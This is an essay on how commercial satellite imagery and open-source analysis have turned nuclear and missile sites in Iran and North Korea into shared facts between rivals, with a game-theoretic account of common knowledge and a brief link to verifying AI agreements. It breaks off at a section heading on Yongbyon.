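# Open-source intelligence and satellite imagery as shared facts: the nuclear record and its use for AI

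## When is a fact shared between rivals?

Open-source intelligence draws findings from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, trade records, photographs and official documents. Since about 2000, a fairly small number of independent analysts at institutes, universities and news organizations, working without access to classified material, have used these sources to find and describe nuclear and missile sites that governments wanted to keep hidden, above all in Iran and North Korea. Governments had done this kind of work for decades, but in secret. The accused state, its rivals and anyone else can examine the newer evidence.

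Albright, Burkhard and Lach argue in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation* (2018) that this work has changed government policies and helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and sites, make its case for inspecting suspect places. Albright heads one of the institutes that do this work, so he is assessing his own field. Their argument also leaves open whether governments on opposite sides of a dispute came to accept the same facts. Arms control depends on that, because rivals who promise each other restraint need a way to check that the promise is being kept. Rival states would need the same for any agreement about artificial intelligence, and large AI data centers, like uranium plants, take up land and use a lot of power.

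### Why a bomb program leaves traces

A nuclear explosive needs some kilograms of a material whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In a 1993 study for the US Congress, *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, the Office of Technology Assessment divided making a weapon into three stages: producing the material, building the device around it, and fitting the device to a missile or aircraft. It judged the first stage the most difficult. It also found that a competent designer could trust a simple fission bomb to work without testing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024) also treats the shortage of usable material as the main constraint on building weapons.

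Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and 99.3 percent uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass, which is slow and expensive. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. At 20 percent the material counts as highly enriched, and weapon-grade usually means 90 percent or more. Despite these percentages, most of the work of reaching weapon-grade goes into enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel, and the rest is quicker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* therefore warns that a country able to enrich for peaceful purposes can usually make enough material for a weapon too.

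In a reactor, neutrons turn part of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The IAEA's working figure for the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out is only 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, according to the 2022 definition that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

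The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is built around this bottleneck. It requires every member without nuclear weapons to place all its nuclear material under safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and regular visits that the IAEA uses to check that nothing has gone to weapons. Members may still enrich and reprocess under those conditions. The Office of Technology Assessment saw a weakness in how the treaty handles undeclared facilities. Members must declare their facilities, but inspectors have no "hunting license" to look for undeclared ones, and by 1993 secret production had probably become a greater danger than theft from inspected plants. An additional protocol, which states may accept or decline, has since given inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards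 strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements in force, 137 with the protocol and 45 without it.

Much therefore depends on finding undeclared plants by their signatures, the visible or measurable features that distinguish one kind of facility from another. A reactor has to get rid of heat, so analysts can look for cooling towers, vapor plumes or warm water running into a river. Enrichment plants are harder to spot. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, Jeffrey Lewis expects a buried one on flat land to show a large open pit until the plant is built and covered, as Iran's plant at Natanz did, and then ventilation structures and an electrical substation. A state can camouflage the finished site, but hiding the pit during construction is much harder.

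### What a commercial satellite shows

What an analyst can see in a satellite image depends most on pixel size. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters of ground. A hall 60 meters long and 20 wide fills twelve of these pixels, so an analyst can tell that something large appeared from one month to the next, but little else. The best images for sale have pixels of 30 to 50 centimeters. At 50 centimeters the same hall fills 4,800 pixels, and doors, vents and parked trucks become visible.

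The resolution of civilian satellite images improved quickly. The first Landsat satellite, in 1972, had 80-meter pixels, and France's SPOT-1 reached 10 meters in 1986. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a report for the European Commission, counted nearly 30 commercial satellites or systems with a resolution of two meters or better, up from one in early 2000. The sharpest images for sale had 31-centimeter pixels.

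How often a satellite passes matters almost as much as how sharp its images are. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, commercial images of the reactor came days apart. In 2011 one company photographed the Fukushima plant a minute before a reactor building exploded and again three minutes after. Fleets of small satellites have since provided more frequent but less sharp images. By 2015 the American company Planet Labs had put 101 of them into orbit, each with three-meter resolution, to photograph the whole Earth every day. Frequent pictures make construction hard to hide. Movement was easier to hide, because most commercial satellites of the time passed over in the late morning, and a state that knew the timetable could keep its trucks indoors until then.

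Ordinary optical images need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own signal and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud, and they can pick out a security fence that vegetation hides from a camera. Photographs often don't show whether a plant is running, and thermal sensors help with this because they record heat. Their pixels are coarse, 100 meters on Landsat and 5.5 meters on a Korean satellite launched in 2015, so they may show that a building is warm but not which pipe is.

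Governments had sharp satellite pictures long before companies did. The first American spy satellites, the CORONA series, improved from 12-meter resolution to 1.5 meters by 1972, and their successors did better than 61 centimeters. Jeffrey Lewis considers the best commercial images nearly as good as today's secret ones. The more important difference is that commercial pictures are easier to publish and to check. A government that publishes a secret picture reveals how well its satellite sees, which helps the target hide better next time. A hostile government can also call the picture a forgery, since it cannot take its own with the same camera. Anyone who doubts a commercial picture can order another of the same place from a company in a different country. Pabian considers this variety of sellers a safeguard for the integrity of the record.

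### Knowing that the other side knows

Suppose two rival governments each hold a good picture of the same site. Even though both know what is there, it matters whether the pictures are secret or public, and philosophers and economists have a precise account of why.

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that the others know it, that the others know they know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard privately that the teacher will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but the fact becomes common knowledge. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave the idea its standard mathematical form, and its simplest example is two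 people who are present at an event and see each other there.

People don't think through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows," and the philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, showed that they don't have to. It is enough that a public event occurs, that anyone with reason to believe it occurred also has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it too, and that the event indicates the fact. He added a condition that rivals may well fail to meet, which is that the people involved must know they share standards of reasoning and background information, so that each can count on the others to draw the same conclusion.

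The political scientist Michael Chwe has applied the idea of common knowledge to collective action, such as a march that people will join only if they expect enough others to come. In *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015), Chwe reports an experiment that Eric Arias ran in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, using a radio-style soap opera against violence toward women. People who listened alone at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude, but attitudes shifted when the program was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. One village is thin evidence about governments, but the contrast applies to satellite images too. An image sitting unsold in a company's catalog resembles the CD, while the same image on front pages, with both foreign ministries taking questions about it, is closer to the loudspeaker.

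Aumann also proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Knowing each other's estimates is not enough. For example, there might be four equally likely states of the world, a, b, c and d, and an event that occurs in a and d. One person can tell only whether the true state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the other can tell only whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. If the true state is a, the first person estimates the event's probability at 1/2, the second estimates it at 1/3, and each knows the other's estimate. They can go on disagreeing because the second person cannot rule out c, and in c the first person would not know whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

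Aumann's premise of a common prior is the doubtful one for rival states. A government convinced for twenty years that its neighbor cheats does not start with the same beliefs as the neighbor's friends. Aumann noted that people who respect one another still disagree heartily, and he passed on the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. Rivals can therefore have common knowledge of a public satellite image and still dispute what it means.

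### A game of restraint

A small game shows the value of publicity. States A and B each choose to race for a weapon or restrain themselves. The numbers are A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 2 | 1 |

Both states like joint restraint best, but each fears restraining alone. Let p be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. On average, restraining is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraining is better for A when 3p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is above one half.

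Now suppose each state thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other has a hidden plant and will race regardless. Each also has secret satellites, which its rival believes have a 45 percent chance of getting a clear picture of the suspect site. In truth, neither state has a plant, and both satellites got clear pictures. A therefore knows that B has no plant, but what B will do depends on whether B has a picture too. Without one, B puts the chance of A's restraint at 40 percent at most, and races. A can therefore expect B to restrain only if B has a picture, which A thinks is 45 percent likely. Restraining is then worth 1.35 to A and racing 1.45, so A races. B races by the same reasoning, and each gets 1 instead of 3, even though both have proof that the other has no plant.

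Suppose a company publishes pictures of both sites, and each government knows the other is looking. A learns that B has seen A's site and knows that A has seen B's, even though the pictures tell A nothing new about B's site. A then no longer has reason to expect B to race out of ignorance. If A now thinks B is 80 percent likely to show restraint, allowing for blunders and ill will, restraint is worth 2.4 to A and racing is worth 1.8. B can make the same calculation.

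A public picture adds little when each state is already confident in the other's satellites. Had each rated the other's at 90 percent, private pictures could have been enough, since A could then have expected restraint with a probability of 0.9. Game theorists call this weaker condition common p-belief, meaning that each side believes the fact with at least probability p, believes with at least probability p that the other does, and so on. The Cold War superpowers may have been in roughly this position, as each had good reason to think the other was photographing it. Pabian quotes an American official, David Sandalow, who called satellite monitoring "an important element of stability" between them. Public images should matter more when one party has poor satellites, or when nobody can tell how good they are.

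The game leaves out several things, including the possibility that each side would gain most by racing alone. If racing alone had a payoff of 4 instead of 2, the expected payoff from racing would be 1 + 3p, which exceeds 3p at every value of p, so no picture could make restraint the better choice in a single round. Openness would then help only by letting others punish a cheat later. A published image of a real plant also pushes both sides toward racing. Even an image showing no plant doesn't guarantee restraint, because "both race" remains a stable outcome if each side keeps expecting it. Nor does an empty site rule out a hidden plant elsewhere in the country.

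Some philosophers also doubt that anyone ever attains common knowledge. In a puzzle by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people try to coordinate by e-mail. Their computers confirm every message and then confirm each confirmation, but any message may get lost. However many confirmations arrive, strict reasoning tells both people to play safe, as if no message had come. Rubinstein thought real people would behave differently. Harvey Lederman argues that real people can coordinate after a message or two because they do not take one another's perfect rationality for granted. Either way, the puzzle is a reason to prefer an event that both sides witness together to a long exchange of private messages.

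### Three levels of agreement

Rivals who look at the same image may agree on some of what it shows and dispute the rest. Suppose a valley was pasture two years ago, and a new commercial satellite image shows a hall there, 150 meters long and half covered with earth, with a double fence, ventilation stacks and a substation. A foreign institute publishes the image and calls the hall a secret enrichment plant.

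The existence of a hall is the easiest point to settle. The accused government can say that an image is old, altered, or of another place, but any newspaper can buy a new one within days. The government may still deny that the hall exists. Both governments would then know that it exists, and know that the other knows, but its existence would not be a shared fact, meaning a claim that rival governments accept in public or at least do not dispute. Public acceptance is a political act, and a government may refuse to accept what everyone can see.

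*Purpose* is harder to establish. The government admits that the hall exists but says it stores ammunition, which would explain the earth, the fence and the ventilation. "Imagery does not come with labels," as Pabian puts it, and interpreting it requires support from other sources, such as purchase records, people who worked there and samples taken by inspectors. If the government later admits that the hall holds centrifuges, the dispute moves to what they are for. Identifying the machines does not settle this, because the same ones can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

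The last question, *breach*, is whether the hall breaks a commitment. The answer depends on legal texts as much as on what is in the valley. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may enrich uranium if it declares the plant and accepts safeguards. The government might say that its duty to declare has not yet begun because no nuclear material has entered the hall, while its rival reads the agreement differently. Sharper images would not settle the disagreement. If the state had never joined the treaty, the same hall would not violate it. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed to an odder case, in which a member builds up a stock of weapon material under full inspection, then withdraws and announces that safeguards no longer apply. Every government could agree on the size of the stock and still disagree about whether the state had broken its word.

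## How did outside analysts expose Iran's sites?

In 2002 Iran was building two underground halls, each the size of four soccer fields, near Natanz in central Iran, and had not declared them to the IAEA. That December a research group in Washington published a commercial satellite image of the site and described it as a possible enrichment plant. Within two months Iran's president acknowledged the plant on television.

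### From a tip to a broadcast

The public story began in August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran had secret nuclear sites at Natanz and near the town of Arak. The group said the Natanz site was for fuel fabrication, which turns already enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Philip Reeker, a State Department spokesman, declined to discuss the claims on 14 August because they involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association, an American group that follows weapons treaties.

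The exiles gave only a rough location for the Natanz site. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington used it to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, an American company that sold satellite images. In *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) call the exiles' information crude, but it led them to an image of the site taken on 16 September 2002, about a month after the announcement. They also bought an image of the Arak site.

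The Institute published its findings on 12 December, and CNN reported them the same day. American officials told the network that the photographs showed two nuclear facilities that no IAEA inspector had been able to visit (CNN, 2002). The next morning, on CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), Hinderstein said that Natanz appeared to be an enrichment plant, "possibly centrifuges," and that the technology could have a civilian use.

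Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, had planned to visit Iran that month, but Iran asked for a later date just before the Institute for Science and International Security published its report, according to the Arms Control Association (2003). On 9 February 2003 President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant at Natanz in a long television speech about Iran's plans to produce reactor fuel, the Institute recorded. ElBaradei's party reached the site on 21 February. They saw about 160 centrifuges connected in a pilot plant, with no uranium in them, and parts for another 1,000. The broadcast may have hurried Khatami's speech, but it did not cause the visit, which the IAEA and Iran had been arranging before the images came out.

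### Reading the buildings

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall. One machine separates very little, so a plant that makes reactor fuel needs tens of thousands of them and a large floor area. The two main halls at Natanz, each about 190 by 170 meters, had room for them, and a smaller underground building next to the halls would serve both. The September image showed very thick walls, which American officials quoted in the press put at more than two meters. A road led down into the excavation, and Albright and Hinderstein thought the shape of its tunnel would protect the plant from a direct hit by a glide bomb. Above ground, a second fenced area held six large buildings with no skylights or exhausts in their roofs.

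The analysts were lucky in their timing. In a second image of Natanz, from February 2003, a roof covered most of the smaller underground building and much of the entrance road was no longer visible.

Most of these features suggest only that Iran feared an air attack. An army might protect an ammunition store or a command post the same way. In its first report, the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) nevertheless rejected the exiles' account of a fuel fabrication plant and judged from the nature of the buildings that centrifuges were the most likely explanation. It based this judgment on the image "and other sources," and the report's opening lines mention confidential sources. The most important step in the argument was therefore only partly open-source. A skeptical government could buy the same image but couldn't question the same informants. Albright and Hinderstein's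 fuller account of March 2003 also describes a quality control laboratory and test equipment inside the fenced buildings, which no satellite could have seen.

The Institute identified a heavy water plant at Arak from the photograph alone, and Hinderstein told CNN that it looked very similar to other heavy water plants. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors use it to slow down neutrons. The power reactor that Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr did not use it, and Iran's research reactors used too little to justify a plant. The analysts therefore suspected that Iran meant to build another reactor, though they had looked for one and not found it.

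The size of the halls at Natanz also let Albright and Hinderstein estimate the plant's output. They allowed roughly one square meter of floor per centrifuge, which put about 50,000 machines into some 60,000 square meters. They assumed that each machine could do up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, for a total of up to 250,000. Iran had announced plans for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power, which would need about 600,000 units a year. Albright and Hinderstein acknowledged that the plant was therefore a plausible size for Iran's civilian plans and much larger than a bomb program requires. But they also calculated that 10,000 units a year, 4 percent of the total, could make enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons annually. A country able to build so large a plant could also make a few thousand extra machines and hide them elsewhere.

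The estimate was rough. Press reports at the time gave a figure of only 5,000 centrifuges, which the two analysts took to be an interim goal. A better estimate would not have shown what the plant was for, because any figure within their range would have suited either a power program or a bomb.

### Who found Natanz?

American intelligence probably knew about Natanz before the exiles who often get the credit for exposing it. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded, relies mainly on the trade journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported in December 2002, citing Western officials, that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. They had secret satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. Around the middle of 2002 the United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates, and a handful of the agency's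 staff in Vienna began studying commercial images of the site. ElBaradei confirmed the timing to the Associated Press. In October Washington also briefed the group of countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports.

Lewis believes that someone leaked the secret to the exiles, who then announced it but got the site's purpose wrong. He infers this from the timing and the mistake, and he expects declassified files to settle the matter eventually. Some of his other evidence is weak. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, called it "flat wrong" to say that Iran had surprised his agencies, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Hibbs's account is stronger because the head of the organization that received the coordinates backed up its dates.

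If Hibbs is right, the secret services found the site and worked out its purpose, and the exiles made its existence public. The Institute added a picture that anyone could buy. According to *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis 2007), Hinderstein was also the first to identify the site publicly as a centrifuge plant. Several governments already knew most of this, but American officials did not want to reveal how they knew it. Albright and Hinderstein had less to protect, at least when publishing the picture.

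By early 2003 the existence of the Natanz plant was a shared fact. Iran acknowledged both sites and called them civilian. It took Khatami's speech and an inspection for Iran and its accusers to agree that the halls were for enrichment, and they still disagreed about whether the uranium was meant for reactors or bombs. The secrecy looked bad, but images of an unfinished hall could not prove that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. The agreement required Iran to admit inspectors only six months before nuclear material entered a new plant, and in February the centrifuges were still empty. Many other governments had agreed to report new plants six months before construction started, but Iran had refused.

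### Explosives at Parchin

Designers of a nuclear weapon can test the conventional explosives that compress its core without using uranium or plutonium. They can do this work in an ordinary-looking building on an army base, so it is much harder to see from space than enrichment. Western intelligence agencies have suggested that Iran carried out such tests more than twenty years ago at Parchin, a large military complex about 30 kilometers southeast of Tehran. Iran has always denied seeking nuclear weapons.

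Suspicion centers on a building called Taleghan 2, which the Israeli military connects to the AMAD Plan, Iran's alleged secret nuclear weapons program from the late 1990s to 2003. Israel bombed the building in October 2024. *Taleghan 2*, the Institute for Science and International Security's assessment of the strike, reported that commercial images had shown renewed activity there for a few years beforehand. After the strike, Iran quickly put a makeshift structure over the ruins, sorted the debris into piles and put up screens. The Institute took this as a sign that Iran was removing sensitive equipment. That inference is reasonable, but a military that had lost equipment for conventional weapons might also want privacy while it cleared up.

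Iran then began to rebuild. The dates below come from Ynet's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying strategic sites amid US tensions* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite imagery shows possible high explosives containment vessel at Taleghan 2*, and The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*.

| Date of images | What they show at Taleghan 2 |
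|---|---|
| 6 November 2024 | Apparent rebuilding, less than two weeks after the strike |
| 12 October 2025 | The frame of a new building, with two smaller structures beside it |
| 14 November 2025 | A metal roof on the main building, with three narrow slits |
| 13 December 2025 | The building partly covered |
| 16 February 2026 | Nothing of the building, which lies under concrete and probably soil |
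| June 2026 | Concrete caps over bomb holes from a second Israeli strike in March |
| 13 September 2026 | A tarp over the site, with cranes and concrete trucks at work around it |

Analysts had only a few weeks to see inside the new building before concrete covered it. In October 2025 the Institute wrote that the building's purpose "cannot be discerned from the imagery" and that many non-nuclear uses were possible (reported in Iran International, 2025). By November it could make out what looked like a long cylinder, about 36 by 12 meters, and suggested it was a vessel for containing explosions. A nuclear weapons program needs such vessels, but makers of conventional weapons use them too.

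The images therefore show that Iran has rebuilt the site twice, but not what the site is for. In July 2026 Ynet reported that Iran was rebuilding Taleghan 2 despite an agreement with the United States to maintain the status quo across its nuclear program. Satellites record construction well, so they could show a breach at any site such a freeze covers, even if the building's purpose were unknown. But this freeze covers only the nuclear program, so Iran could answer that a building on an army base is not part of it, and the dispute would again be about what the building is for.

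### Missile plants

Missile factories are easier to recognize, partly because analysts already know where many of them are. Iran has plants at Parchin and Shahrud for mixing solid missile propellant, which requires large machines. Israel bombed both plants in June 2025, and three months later the Associated Press found new construction there in Planet Labs images. Experts said the large mixers still seemed to be missing, according to JNS's *Satellite Images Show Iran Restarting Missile-Production Sites*. Without them, the plants would not yet be producing fuel.

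Frequent pictures also let analysts date such work closely. William Goodhind, an imagery analyst with the group Contested Ground, told reporters that repairs to a roof at a missile base near Qom began on 17 November 2025 and were probably complete ten days later. At another base, south of Shiraz, he saw clearance and rebuilding but judged that the main compound had not returned to full capacity.

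In these cases the images are evidence of both the sites' existence and their purpose, since earlier evidence had already linked them to missiles. The images don't show whether Iran broke a commitment, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit missiles and any violation would have to be of some other commitment.

### Bombed sites without inspectors

Since June 2025, satellite imagery has had to replace inspections at most of Iran's important nuclear sites. Israel began its attack on 13 June and the United States joined on 22 June, and together they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Further strikes hit nuclear facilities in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let the IAEA into the sites bombed in 2025 when the agency's board met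 on 19 November 2026. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

Iran has told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat is gone, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, wants the war to end permanently and Iran's other conditions to be met first, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has proposed "gradual, technical steps" toward the inspectors' return. The IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges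 Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

Much of the uncertainty concerns roughly 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors measured this stock before the strikes but have not seen it since. Satellites can't detect a few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel, so analysts have watched what Iran does around the places where it might be.

In December 2025 Iran built a roof over the wrecked pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and by early January it had built a similar one over a damaged building at Isfahan. CBS News' *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites* (2026) quoted three analysts from different organizations. They believed Iran wanted to hide its work from satellites, probably while it searched the rubble for equipment or uranium. None of them thought it was rebuilding. Iran has not explained the roofs.

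The Isfahan roof shows how much analysts have to infer. Nobody outside Iran has publicly established what the building was for, although Israel said its strikes there hit sites for making centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security looked for clues in the history of the ruin next door (*New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site*, 2026). Iran had extended that building in 2020 and put an anti-drone cage around it after a June 2021 attack on another site, at Karaj. The Institute thought it plausible that this building was one of those Israel meant.

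Isfahan also has a tunnel complex under a mountain. Images showed two of its three entrances packed with soil in late January 2026 and the third covered by 8 February, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show all entrances to Iran's Isfahan nuclear site* (2026). The Institute noted that Iran had done much the same in the days before the American strikes of June 2025, and concluded that Iran feared an air attack or a raid to seize uranium. The second war began less than three weeks after the third entrance was covered, so the fear was well founded. The soil does not prove that uranium is behind it, but Grossi said in March that his agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in the tunnels.

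Isfahan also shows how far imagery falls short of inspection. In 2002 outsiders had a picture of a plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared, but they cannot pinpoint the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels, but in November 2026 the agency told its members that it knew neither the plant's exact location nor whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

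Iran has dug another complex, which analysts call Pickaxe, into a mountain about two kilometers from Natanz. Lewis wrote in June 2025 that Iran had moved a centrifuge production line there in 2022. He and his colleagues estimated the underground space at 10,000 square meters or more and did not know what else it might hold. In February 2026, images showed dump trucks and cement mixers as Iran strengthened two of the entrances. By September, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez 2026) reported more construction at the site that year than at any time in its history. Grossi said the same month that the IAEA had also seen the building work. The construction is therefore well established, and part of its purpose is too if Lewis is right about the production line, but the use of the remaining space is unknown.

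This activity does not prove that Iran is reviving its nuclear program. In October 2026, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the nuclear plants damaged in either war. His statement can be consistent with the reports on Taleghan 2, which is part of a military complex. But he had no access to any of the damaged plants, so he could not rule out work under a roof or inside a tunnel. Many of the press reports on these sites also rely on one group of analysts, at the Institute. Goodhind and the analysts quoted by CBS News reached similar conclusions on several points, which adds some support, but they were largely using images from the same two American companies, Planet Labs and Vantor.

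### The mountain at Behjatabad

In 2026 Ben Tzion Macales, an Israeli open-source researcher, identified another underground site, at Behjatabad in central Iran. Lebanon24's *صور فضائية تكشف تحصينات سرية.. إيران تسرّع بناء منشأة غامضة!* (2026) reproduced the detailed account that the Institute published on 25 November. Vantor had used earlier, free Sentinel-2 images to reconstruct the start of the work. Ground clearing first appeared between 7 and 12 December 2025. A new road was under construction by 11 January, work at one tunnel area was visible on 3 April, and a pile of excavated rock had appeared by 28 April. A second tunnel area began to appear in June. A sharper image from 24 November showed the beginnings of an outer barrier that could eventually enclose about 5,000 hectares, an area nearly as large as Manhattan.

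Cheap, low-resolution images were enough to date each stage of construction, often to within days. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) reported that, according to the Institute's researchers, the images did not establish the site's purpose or confirm a nuclear link. The site's location, 62 kilometers from both the Isfahan nuclear complex and Pickaxe Mountain, suggests a nuclear use, but Iran has military tunnels in many places. The Institute thought the site might be for missiles or other major weapons and could not rule out a nuclear use.

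Sam Lair, a researcher on nuclear weapons and missiles, compared the layout of Behjatabad with that of known Iranian bases. He thought it might be a new missile base for the Revolutionary Guards, according to Israel National News' *Satellite images reveal mysterious facility in Iran* (2026). He added that analysts would need to look at the buildings Iran has yet to put up there.

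## How did analysts track North Korea's weapons programs?

Almost three years before the Natanz picture appeared, the Federation of American Scientists, a private group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of a North Korean missile range. The group generally backed arms control and hoped to influence public opinion about how dangerous the range was. According to PBS's *Spy Photos That Made History*, this was the first time a non-governmental organization had used high-resolution commercial images to independently examine a facility that worried American intelligence.

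### The missile range at Nodong

North Korea reportedly finished a missile range near the town of Nodong, on its east coast, in 1988 and fired two missiles from it in the next eleven years. The second flew over Japan in August 1998, and Americans who wanted a national missile defense pointed to the site as one of the main threats. The range was a high priority for American spy satellites, but the US government published none of their pictures. On 1 November 1999 Ikonos, a private satellite with one-meter resolution, photographed the range. Its owner, Space Imaging, released the pictures in early January 2000.

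In the Federation of American Scientists' *No-dong*, John Pike, who ran the federation's space program, describes one launch pad, a missile assembly building about 500 meters to the west, and a control building 850 meters to the northwest, connected by unpaved roads and trails. He found no railway, paved road, fuel store or staff housing. American developers typically fly a large intercontinental missile at least twenty times before they rely on it. Testing at that pace requires hundreds of resident staff and roads that don't turn to mud under heavy traffic. Pike therefore concluded that North Korea could not develop a reliable missile there. "It's the mouse that roared," he said in Broad (2000), *Spy Photos of Korea Missile Site Bring Dispute*.

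The images also contradicted a North Korean defector, who had reported that the authorities ordered everyone within 80 kilometers of the base to move out. The Ikonos images showed farming villages close to the launch pad, and comparison with a 1971 CORONA spy photograph showed that the villages had grown.

Pike's critics accepted what the images showed. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who ran a conservative research group, told Broad that he would be surprised if the base were anything but modest, since North Korea could not feed its own people, but he thought a crude missile could still do grave harm. R. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, argued in Anselmo (2000), *Commercial Images Detail North Korean Missile Site*, that a country bent on blackmail needs only a missile that can hit a large area of Japan or, later, the United States. He added that North Korea had a long history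 of hiding equipment underground.

The images are good evidence that the range could not support frequent tests. Pike also inferred that North Korea's ambitions were modest, but that follows only if its leaders wanted a missile as reliable as an American one. Woolsey doubted that they did, and sharper images of the range would not have shown whether he was right.

### Heat and water at Yongbyon

North Korea's main nuclear complex is at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang. It has a small reactor, with an electrical output of about five megawatts, that makes plutonium for weapons. It also has a reprocessing plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, a newer light-water reactor, and several halls of centrifuges. IAEA inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and open sources, much as outside analysts do, according to The Korea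 Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

The reactors are the easiest part to track because they draw cooling water from the Kuryong River and discharge it back. One image of the outflow shows only that water was running when the satellite passed, so analysts collect many. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) describes discharges on 12 March and 25 April that matched many other images since January, and steam from the Radiochemical Laboratory's thermal plant on 18 and 20 April. The steam was taken as a sign of "at least limited operations," though a thermal plant can also run just to heat a building.

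Operators run the reactor for a long cycle, remove the spent fuel and only then reprocess it, so activity at the laboratory is stronger evidence of reprocessing when it follows a pause at the reactor. In June 2025 the IAEA judged that the reactor was probably in its seventh cycle and that reprocessing had probably resumed (UN News, 2025). The amount of plutonium is much harder to establish because it depends on the reactor's power and how long the fuel stays inside. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, estimated in March 2026 that the North might have extracted around 100 kilograms over 30 years, including 16 kilograms in the previous year.

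The light-water reactor also needs cooling water from the same river. Workers have reinforced a weir damaged by seasonal floods and built structures to regulate the water level. Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, reported this work as a sign that the government wanted a steady supply for both reactors. The IAEA believes the light-water reactor has been operating since April 2026, according to Head Topics' *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant* (2026). Reactors of this type usually generate electricity, but they also produce plutonium, so analysts cannot tell from cooling water which purpose matters more to North Korea.

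Centrifuges release far less heat than a reactor, so analysts look for smaller signs, such as a warm roof in a thermal image, snow that melts on one building but stays on its neighbors, or cooling units beside a hall. Using images from January and February 2021, three analysts writing for 38 North, a website on North Korea published by the Stimson Center in Washington, concluded that the enrichment plant had probably run all winter while the older reactor stood idle. Park's *38 North: Signs of Operation at North Korea's Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant* summarizes their findings. The analysts already knew which building held the centrifuges, and they could not have identified it from heat alone.

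### The hall that Hecker saw

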